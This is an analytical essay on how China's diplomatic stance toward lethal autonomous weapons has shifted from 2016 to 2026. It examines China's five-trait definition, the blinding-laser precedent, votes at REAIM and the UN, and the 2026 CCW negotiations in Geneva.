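In April 2018 China told other governments in Geneva that it wanted a new treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the Chinese delegation said it would cover use, but not development or production. Under such a treaty, a country could develop autonomous weapons and stockpile thousands of them, as long as it never used one in war.

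China's proposal on autonomous weapons has changed several times since 2016. It looks like good evidence that Chinese diplomats keep China's options open, but its meaning depends on which weapons it covers and why it would ban their use but not their development.

### The 2016 protocol and the 2018 ban

The *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) made a fairly strong case against autonomous weapons. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It said they could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did. It also warned that developing and using them would make war cheaper, easier to start and more frequent. China objected that countries' existing legal reviews of their own new weapons differ from state to state and have no binding force. It therefore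 supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's existing protocol on blinding laser weapons.

That paper's warning covered development as well as use, but the proposed protocol dealt only with use. China also dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase most campaigners prefer, as too vague to replace a strict definition of the human role.

By April 2018 China seemed less interested in new law. A new position paper that month left out the binding protocol, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The position paper mentioned only considering how general legal norms apply, and opposed any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. It also described LAWS by five characteristics so demanding that few weapons would have them all. Yet a few days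 later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Wareham (2018), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, wrote in *Report on Activities* that China had never before expressed a desire to conclude such a protocol. The report also recorded the delegation's answer about development and production, but the campaign still counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law at the same meeting, so China appeared much more willing to negotiate new law than the other large military powers.

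On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took the timing as a sign that the commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. China had not promised to stop building them, and a ban on use would allow the contest.

### Restraint in development

China did address development in later papers, but in weaker terms. In December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in general to a CCW review conference. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes him as saying that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. He added that China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. China would give up little by taking that position if, as PLA writers believe, the United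 States is ahead.

Zhao (2021) reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, for the state-run China Daily, that the paper dealt with research and development, deployment and use. In its passage on law and ethics, China asks countries to put people's well-being first, comply with humanitarian law, reduce casualties and prevent misuse. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* quotes the passage and cites a description of such documents as "more aspirational than actionable". That seems fair, since a government could endorse the whole passage without changing a weapons programme.

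The most detailed text is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. For the unacceptable ones, China again suggested a legal instrument modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, but did not say whether it should forbid use, production or both. The reference to lasers suggests a ban on use. China's delegation explicitly exempted development and production in an answer in 2018, but the 2022 paper doesn't repeat that exemption.

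The paper also says that countries need more "self-restraint" in research and development. China's position therefore combines a possible binding ban on the use of a few weapons with an appeal for voluntary restraint in research. Each country would choose its own rules for acceptable weapons according to its national situation.

### When conditions are mature

China has since made its support for a treaty more conditional. According to a text from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its delegation told a UN General Assembly committee in October 2025 that it supported negotiating a binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". The delegation said governments should first agree on how to characterize the weapons and what the rules would cover.

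In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum traces similar wording to a 2024 statement. China had already called definitions the precondition for discussing other aspects of LAWS in 2016, but it did not attach that condition to its stated support for a protocol. Because the CCW works by consensus, any government, including China's, can now reject the definitions and keep the condition from being met.

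In November 2025 China submitted another paper to the treaty's members. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for LAWS and asks for substantive progress as soon as possible, but mentions neither a ban nor a new binding instrument. The omission doesn't prove much, because the paper covers the whole treaty and much of it is about landmines.

As of March 2026, Mako saw no change in China's position and expected none soon. In June 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting that the military application of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A government that believes this has little reason to propose a ban on development. It could still want limits on use, and China was at least nominally willing to support a new protocol at the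 review conference in November 2026.

### Five traits, all required

Under the 2022 paper, an unacceptable weapon has these basic characteristics:

1. Lethality, meaning that it carries enough lethal payload and has the means to deliver it.
2. Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes in it or controls it during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination, meaning that once it has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
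4. Indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution, meaning that it learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

China then proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon that lacks even one would escape.

Most people who discuss autonomous weapons use the term much more broadly than China does. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the common characterization covers any weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, regardless of whether it learns or whether anyone can stop it.

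Many of the campaigners in Geneva would worry about a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and dives at the first one it finds. Nobody approves the attack, but an operator can recall the munition until it starts its dive. Many would also worry about a swarm of armed drones that one soldier releases over a district with orders to destroy armoured vehicles. The drones find the vehicles and divide them up among themselves, but the soldier can stop them all with a command.

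| Trait | Recallable loitering munition | Swarm with a stop command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout the task | Doubtful, because the operator can intervene | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Impossible to terminate | No | No, as long as the radio link works |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it searches for radars | No, it searches for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | No, the drones change formation but acquire no new functions |

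Neither weapon comes close to the proposed ban's threshold. Even without a recall function, the munition would fall outside the ban because it would still attack only radars and learn nothing. If an enemy jammed the swarm's radio link and blocked the stop command, the swarm might count as impossible to terminate, but it would still use the abilities its designers gave it to look for armoured vehicles. The ban also appears not to cover the Chinese swarm Atlas, whether or not its operators can contact it.

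The wording on indiscriminate killing is especially permissive, because it covers only weapons that attack regardless of target. A badly made munition that looks for radars but often mistakes civilian vehicles for them would not fit that description, though using it might well be illegal. Mako similarly argues that weapons outside the ban could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality. Banning weapons that do attack regardless of target would add little to existing law. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, points out that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

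An old-fashioned landmine is lethal, needs no operator, may be impossible for the person who buried it to switch off, and will kill a child as readily as a soldier. The CCW has separate rules for mines, and China would probably class them as automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction the 2022 paper calls for experts to draw. But a drone with the same four properties would also fall outside the ban if it didn't learn.

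A ban has to combine several traits, because any single one would cover far too many weapons. Lethality alone would include every rifle, and the inability to stop a weapon after launch would include artillery shells. But a ban on lethal weapons that act without human control and cannot be stopped would require only three of the five traits, and would cover many more systems than one requiring all five. It might also cover some fire-and-forget missiles, which may be one reason no major military power is eager to propose it.

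Britain also sets a high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* agrees that China's definition is extremely narrow, but criticizes the British one on similar grounds. The British definition covers only systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Both definitions exclude less autonomous weapons, including most of those that armies are likely to have soon.

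### Weapons in neither category

Under the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. As written, this is a demanding standard, and the jammed swarm and the loitering munition without a recall function would both fail it. But neither weapon meets the paper's definition of unacceptable, so they fall outside both of China's categories.

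China did ask for more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution, and said the traits were "not limited to" the five it listed. It may have been inviting other governments to improve the definition. Taken literally, though, the phrase allows more traits to be added, and because a weapon must have every trait to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban further.

Chinese specialists have sometimes called for more human control than the government's working paper requires. A working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) noted in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. The group understood it to mean that humans confirm the weapon's work at critical points, including before a strike. The government's paper requires only that people can suspend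 an acceptable weapon. An operator supervising 200 drones might be able to suspend them but not confirm each strike, which would meet only the government's standard.

Mako concludes that the Chinese framework fits "on the loop" supervision better than direct approval of each attack, and worries that it would be hard to say who is responsible when a supervised weapon kills the wrong people. He also calls meaningful human control China's consistent standard, which is too generous because China rejected the phrase in 2016.

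### A weapon that outgrows its design

The evolution trait is the closest these papers come to the worry about losing control of advanced AI. In 2018, well before ChatGPT, China described a machine that acquires abilities nobody expected. The CISS glossary translates the phrase as "exceeding human prediction", which suggests that the concern is unpredictability, and not merely that the weapon might perform better than expected. According to Kania, the 2018 paper also recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control".

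Somebody involved in drafting China's position had probably thought about learning systems that act in ways their designers did not intend, but the papers don't show how much the government cares about that risk. China proposed to ban only weapons that evolve and also kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped and have no human control. A self-improving drone with a working off switch would remain legal, however surprising its new abilities were.

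Adding evolution to the list also makes the ban narrower. Its inclusion could reflect a fear of weapons that learn, or a wish to ensure that no actual weapon would ever qualify. Fear would be a much more likely motive if evolution, alone or together with lethality, had been enough for a ban.

The trait also does not cover some of the ways AI can surprise its makers. It describes a weapon that learns by interacting with its environment and expands what it can do. A developer could freeze a trained model before delivery and still find that it behaves in combat in ways no test revealed. That weapon has not evolved in the paper's sense, but its commander may be just as unable to predict what it will do.

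The PLA would probably lose little by giving up the weapon China describes. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to release fully autonomous killer robots, given its centralized command culture. If the maker of Atlas achieves its goal of swarms that keep learning during operations, the evolution trait in China's definition may begin to matter, but only for a swarm that also has the other four traits.

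### What the laser protocol forbids

China's own papers point to a precedent in Protocol IV of the CCW, the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995). It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone, but it does not prohibit their development, production or stockpiling. A ban on use that allows development therefore has a precedent in the CCW, and China did not invent the idea for its own convenience.

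*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck 1996), an insider's account by a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that ten states at the Vienna talks wanted to ban production as well. Four states, which it does not name, objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The conference did declare that it recognized the need for a "total prohibition" of these weapons.

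China was fairly constructive in those talks. Before the conference, its only stated view on lasers was that delegates should concentrate on landmines, but it was ready to negotiate from the first session. It criticized a German draft as too lenient because the draft banned orders to blind people but did not cover a soldier who did so on his own initiative. The Chinese company Norinco had been marketing a portable laser that year, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure the eyes of enemy combatants. After the protocol, Doswald-Beck saw indications that Norinco had withdrawn the laser. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser at about the same time.

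In this case a rule about use seems to have discouraged production too, presumably because there is little point in making a weapon that nobody may fire or sell. This is the best argument for taking China's proposal seriously, but it is weaker for autonomous weapons because autonomy may be only one of a weapon's modes. A manufacturer can build a drone for lawful use under remote control and add the forbidden mode later with a software update. The drones would then be ready on the first day of a war, and an adversary would have to plan for that.

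China's proposal is also weaker than its model, Protocol IV, which forbids transfer because Austria argued that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a country outside the treaty. In 2018 the Chinese delegation stressed that its ban was "limited to use only", which, taken literally, would allow exports. This omission is significant because China sells armed drones to many foreign militaries.

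The other difference is in the definition. Protocol IV applies to a laser whether blinding people is its only combat function or one of several. Its drafters added those words so that a second, harmless purpose would not exempt a weapon. China's list exempts any weapon that lacks even one of the listed traits.

The laser talks also count against China's demand that governments agree on definitions before negotiating. Delegates in Vienna were still arguing over how to define permanent blindness while they wrote the treaty. They settled on a measure of eyesight that experts had told them was poorly suited to laser injuries, and agreed that they could revisit the question later.

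### Could anyone verify a ban on development?

A more charitable explanation is that China left out development because nobody could enforce a ban on it. The software that helps a civilian drone recognize a truck can also help a weapon find one. GIGA argues that this dual use makes traditional arms control obsolete, because autonomous weapons emerge from civilian AI. China's 2022 paper also mentions dual use, though mainly as a reason to keep the definition narrow. It predicted that a wider discussion would cause more disagreement and make a result less likely.

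The reasons China gives are mostly about keeping the technology, not about the difficulty of verifying a ban on development. In 2018 it said it did not want the talks to impede the development of AI. In 2022 it warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence and their right to use technology peacefully. A government could make both arguments even if inspectors had full access to every laboratory.

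China exempted both research and production from its proposed ban, but the difficulty of verification would justify exempting research better than production. An inspector may not be able to tell what an image-recognition model is for, but could more easily identify a factory that assembles warheads and drones, even if the autonomous mode is hidden in the software. States have also banned development without being able to check it. The Biological Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, prohibits the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspection system.

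Use is also hard to verify. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition. A UN panel reported in 2021 that such munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The head of the manufacturer replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. It is hard for an outside observer to tell which account is right, because the drone and the damage look the same in both cases. If verification were China's main concern, a ban on use would do little to address it.

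### A shield for China, pressure on others

Kania suggested that China might have a more self-interested motive: to keep its own programmes while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence over weapons policy. The suggestion draws on the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", which treats law as a means to delegitimize an opponent. Kania presented this motive as a possibility worth considering and did not claim to have evidence of it.

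Much in the texts supports the idea that the proposal protects Chinese programmes. It exempts development and production, and perhaps exports, and it is hard to name a single known Chinese weapon with all five traits. Protection explains details that the laser precedent and the difficulty of verification do not, above all the requirement that a weapon have every trait to be banned. But protection need not have been the only purpose, because a government could sincerely want a modest ban and also make sure that the ban would not restrict its own programmes.

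There is less evidence that China meant the proposal to put pressure on the United States. China's definition would exclude American drones as well as its own, so the United States could sign without giving up any known weapon. China could embarrass Washington only through a headline that China wanted a ban and the United States did not, which it got in April 2018. If China were relying on this tactic, it would probably keep demanding immediate negotiations. Instead, it has said since at least 2024 that negotiations should wait, which helps the governments that oppose a treaty.

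### The charge of strategic ambiguity

In 2018, Kania described China's stance as strategic ambiguity, meaning that China left its position unclear on purpose to preserve its freedom of action. At the time, it was unclear whether China wanted a treaty and how it would apply the five characteristics. Kania also pointed out that the PLA's own dictionary defines an AI weapon much more broadly than the diplomats defined LAWS. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) reviewed Chinese official, military and academic writing on the subject and also found that China uses ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation with national security. They found too that Chinese authors actively debate ethics and that Party-led human control is one of their defining principles.

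The 2022 paper clarified the position by stating that a weapon must have all five traits to fall under the ban. Since then, the better criticism has been that the ban is narrow, as Mako emphasizes. It is still unclear what "always under human control" requires, whether the ban would cover exports, and who decides when conditions are mature.

China's unclear position may not be deliberate. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, agree that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow definition that excludes uses of AI it regards as beneficial. But they attribute this combination to the practices of different Chinese actors in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. These practices produce different ideas of acceptable human control and pull China's position in different directions.

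Disagreement within the Chinese government may partly explain the events of April 2018. China left a binding protocol out of its position paper and then asked for one within days, which a government with a settled plan had little reason to do. Diplomats may have wanted to join the majority of developing countries, while their colleagues wanted to protect an industry or a weapons programme. A ban on using weapons that nobody had built may have been all they could agree on.

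## China's votes and signatures at REAIM and the United Nations

China's working papers describe a treaty that governments have not begun to negotiate. Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have also had to respond to finished texts from the REAIM summits and the United Nations General Assembly. These texts are not legally binding, so a government that accepts one makes at most a political commitment.

The table compares China's choices with those of the United States and Russia. The main source for the summits is *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. The 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

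| Date | Text | China | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| February 2023 | US-led Political Declaration on military AI | Did not join | Launched it | Did not join |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on LAWS | Abstained | For | Against |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Declined | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
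| 2 December 2024 | Resolution 79/62 on LAWS | Not against | Not against | Against |
| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | Not against | For | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/57 on LAWS | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | Very probably for | Against | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against | Against |
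| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Declined | Declined | Did not endorse |
| October 2026 | Next resolution on LAWS | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The Assembly votes on each resolution twice, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then in full session. The totals differ a little. For example, the 2025 resolution on LAWS passed in committee, as L.41, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It passed in the full Assembly by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The table gives the full Assembly's totals, except in the last row.

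A few entries in the table are inferences. The United Nations account of the 2024 vote on LAWS lists the three opponents (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) but not the 15 countries that abstained, so the table has "not against" for both China and the United States. For the 2025 military AI resolution, the UN lists five opponents and five abstainers. China is in neither group, so it either voted in favor or did not vote. It probably voted in favor, because a permanent member of the Security Council would rarely miss such a vote. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution on nuclear command or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents the UN lists, so it presumably abstained.

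In October 2026, 163 states backed the next LAWS resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. China's vote is unconfirmed, so the result does not show whether Beijing had changed its position in the weeks before the Geneva conference that November.

### The Hague and Seoul

The text from The Hague was easy to sign because it mostly invited governments to keep discussing military AI and to draw up national strategies for it. More than 50 countries endorsed it. RSIS correctly reports that China endorsed this text but not the one from the second summit, in Seoul. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the impression that China refused at both summits, but it treats them as if they had produced a single "blueprint for action", which was the name of the Seoul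 text only.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the same summit in The Hague. It lists good practices for military AI, such as testing and review by senior officials, and more than 50 countries have joined. China's refusal to join is weak evidence of its views on military AI, because Beijing would have found it awkward to join a document that Washington wrote and administers even if it agreed with all of it. Russia's absence from the first REAIM text is even weaker evidence of Russian views, since the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia.

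China's decision in Seoul is harder to explain. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the September 2024 summit, but China, which sent a delegation, declined to. The Blueprint was more specific than its predecessor and included a request that governments keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This closely followed a 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France. By endorsing it, China would have adopted its rivals' wording at a summit hosted by an American ally.

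Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China is unlikely to have refused because it wants machines to make that decision. The Seoul passage is broader because it also covers "informing" a decision, which could include early warning and intelligence analysis, and a military might well want AI for both.

China's vote on the nuclear resolution of December 2025 fits this reading. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. This covers much more than the launch decision. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution despite their earlier pledge, and so did Russia. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals,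 which would explain all of these votes.

Even so, China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the resolution, which bears more directly on AI-driven escalation to nuclear war than any other text in the table. Its abstention is weak evidence against the claim that Beijing is unusually careless about this danger. None of the texts deals with losing control of general AI.

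### The refusal in A Coruña

China declined to endorse the text from the third summit, in A Coruña, even though that text, according to RSIS, left out human control of nuclear weapons. This suggests that the nuclear passage was not China's only objection.

Delegations from 85 countries attended the summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn reports that 35 countries initially signed the declaration. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsers. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Governments would also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

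Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's summary of his speech. Li asked all countries to give up the obsession with absolute military advantage, keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role. He said China would advance military intelligentization and keep its policy transparent, but would not enter an AI arms race. Most of what he said is compatible with the 20 principles, and the summary includes no reason for China's refusal of them.

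Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, did give reasons, writing that "responsible use" is too vague, that the declaration does nothing to offset the lead of countries that started early, and that it could entrench Western dominance of the technology. Jin wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable rules. Jin also thought that China and the United States both saw little value in a non-binding text, and that neither could be sure the other would comply.

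Jin writes for a newspaper and does not speak for the Foreign Ministry, but is unusually frank about China's wish to avoid binding commitments. Jin explains the American refusal in almost the same way, saying that Washington wants to keep its lead, its flexibility in deploying AI and its ambiguity about autonomous weapons. Jin calls it preserving "strategic space" when China keeps its options open. Jin's two complaints are also in tension, because a declaration too weak to be worth signing would hardly constrain China's research. They are consistent if Jin's real worry is that a weak text would become the first draft of a stronger one.

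The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone might be safer with restrictions but nobody wants to be the only one to accept them. He said Russia and China are moving very fast, which makes it urgent both to develop AI and to use it responsibly.

### Does China prefer the UN?

China says it prefers rules made at the United Nations, where every country has a say, and its record gives this some support. It refused two REAIM texts but did not oppose the UN's resolutions on military AI. The United States refused the REAIM text in A Coruña and also voted against the UN's military AI text in 2025, after voting for a similar one the year before. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized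 control over a critical technology". A country that objected to international rules as such would probably refuse in both places, whereas China's choices differed, as one would expect if the forum mattered to it.

RSIS doubts that the UN competes with REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also sponsored both UN resolutions on military AI, to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. This is a good argument against the idea that the UN track drew governments away from the A Coruña summit. It is less persuasive about China, because a government may be more willing to support an idea in a forum where it has more influence and US allies are not the hosts.

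A bigger difficulty is that the UN's military AI resolutions committed governments to very little. The 2025 text urged countries to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. Its Dutch sponsor told the First Committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. A government with no preference between the two forums could easily vote for that and refuse REAIM's 20 principles on testing and oversight.

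The other UN resolutions partly separate the two explanations. China abstained on the LAWS texts of 2023 and 2025 and on the nuclear one, even though all of them came from the UN, its preferred institution. It has been most supportive of texts about holding discussions and more reserved about texts that lead towards rules. The forum probably matters to Beijing, but the content seems to matter more.

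The content of the texts also seems to best explain why China signed in The Hague but not afterwards. The first text committed it to almost nothing. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. RSIS points out that relations between Washington and Beijing had also worsened, but they were already strained in February 2023, when an American fighter had just shot down a Chinese balloon.

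A missing signature is still weak evidence of how a government regards AI risk. Only about half the countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its text. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitate to sign anything jointly, a reason unrelated to AI. The other 40 or so that did not sign are unlikely to have all put military advantage before safety. The United States declined too, so China's refusal does not show that it cares less about safety than Washington does.

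### Why abstain on autonomous weapons?

China's abstention on the 2025 LAWS resolution is strange, because the resolution included much of what China says it wants. It called on the members of the CCW, China's preferred forum, to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It set no deadline and didn't require the instrument to be binding. Stop Killer Robots complained that the text failed to launch negotiations.

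China may have objected to a second forum. Governments opened a track outside the CCW when they first took up the subject in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The 2024 resolution created new talks in New York open to every UN member, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and representatives of 96 countries attended them in May 2025. A government that wants the CCW to keep control of the subject might have good reason not to vote for those talks. But China still abstained on the 2025 resolution, which only encouraged countries to hold "further exchanges" and did not order another round in New York.

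China may also have disliked the text's reference to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who has called for a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. China's own proposal has a similar two-tier design, but its five-trait test would ban far fewer weapons, so a vote for the resolution could have looked like support for a much wider ban.

These are guesses, and the vote has many possible explanations. The other abstainers were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which have no obvious common policy on AI. Poland borders Russia's ally Belarus and may want autonomous weapons for its defence, a reason Iran would not share. China did not want to endorse the resolution even though a yes vote would have had very little consequence for it, since the resolution was certain to pass and bound nobody.

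The United States shifted its position more than China did. It voted for the first LAWS resolution in 2023 and against the third in 2025, and the presidency changed between the two votes. Russia has been the most consistent of the three. Its delegate announced a no vote on the first text in 2023 and objected to several paragraphs, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

### The September 2026 session in Geneva

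The detailed bargaining took place in the CCW's expert group, the GGE. In November 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). With this compromise wording, countries that wanted a treaty and countries that wanted guidelines could both agree to start drafting and leave the argument about legal force for later.

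The Dutch chair revised a single draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Large disagreements remained, including over how to define the weapons, which ones to prohibit and how much human involvement to require.

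The group met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Diplomats told Reuters that most delegations supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed. American officials had formally approached at least six governments for support.

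Xinhua relayed a Washington Post account of the last day, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The session was closed to civil society observers, and the UN's cameras were off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, who revised the text so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up. The two countries got requirements removed that weapons work predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-chosen targets before a strike.

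The group then agreed on the weakened text, The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Some of the deleted safeguards resembled rules already in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. President Trump had ordered a revision of that directive in June, and the new version was still unpublished in late September. American diplomats may have been unwilling to promise other countries something that their own government was about to change.

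China's role is unclear. Xinhua, a state agency with good reason to publicise American obstruction, did not report what the Chinese delegation did while the deletions went through. Under the consensus rule, China could have refused to accept the weakened text, but so could any of the 70 countries that had wanted a stronger one. Those countries evidently preferred a poor text to none, so China's acceptance is no better evidence of indifference than theirs.

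### The Review Conference in November

Russia blocked the agenda when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. China was not one of the seven sponsors. By midweek there was wide support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

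Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording as it weakened. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegations had put all of its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The alternatives now included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone in the room seemed to know what it meant.

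Supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions during the night. They replaced the framework protocol with a protocol, then with an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then with an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text proposed only to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, without settling its legal force. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms had been removed by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations.

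The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and ABC News reports that the work is to run until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still did not want a binding treaty, and had suggested taking five years just to settle the mandate.

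There is little evidence of what China said at the conference. The statement that it expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol comes from the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, and the Guardian applied the phrase to a group that also included Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO countries. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press report on ABC News mentions a Chinese position. Without the text of a Chinese speech from the conference, it is impossible to tell whether China supported the proposal, was merely willing to go along with it, or repeated that it would support a treaty once conditions are mature.

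An explicit endorsement of negotiations by 2028 would be a real change, because China would have dropped its demand that governments first agree on definitions. China probably repeated its old position, since that would be consistent with everything it has told the UN since 2024. A reporter could fairly have summarised that position as willingness.

### Support that costs nothing

Suppose China did endorse negotiations outright. It would still have done so in a forum where Russia was almost sure to stop them.

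Suppose a government considers a binding treaty ten times as bad as the embarrassment of opposing a popular proposal. It should oppose the treaty unless it thinks the chance that someone else will block it is above 90 percent. Above that threshold, it does better to declare support, because it avoids the embarrassment and will probably never face the treaty. After September, and after Russia had blocked even the agenda on the first day, a government could reasonably have put the chance that high. A government that sincerely wanted the treaty would also have declared support, so the declaration is only weak evidence of sincerity.

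The risk to China was smaller than the calculation assumes, because agreeing to negotiate would not have bound it to a treaty. China could have joined the talks, insisted on its five traits and used the consensus rule to block anything broader at every later stage. Even without Russia, supporting a mandate would have carried fairly little risk.

Several governments, however, turned down the same bargain. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that argued for a non-binding agreement instead of a binding one. They could rely on Russia's opposition as easily as China could. If China was more forthcoming than they were, it at least cared more about how the majority saw it, and it may have objected less to a treaty. But the others may simply have been more candid, or may have expected their own parliaments and newspapers to hold them to whatever they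 said.

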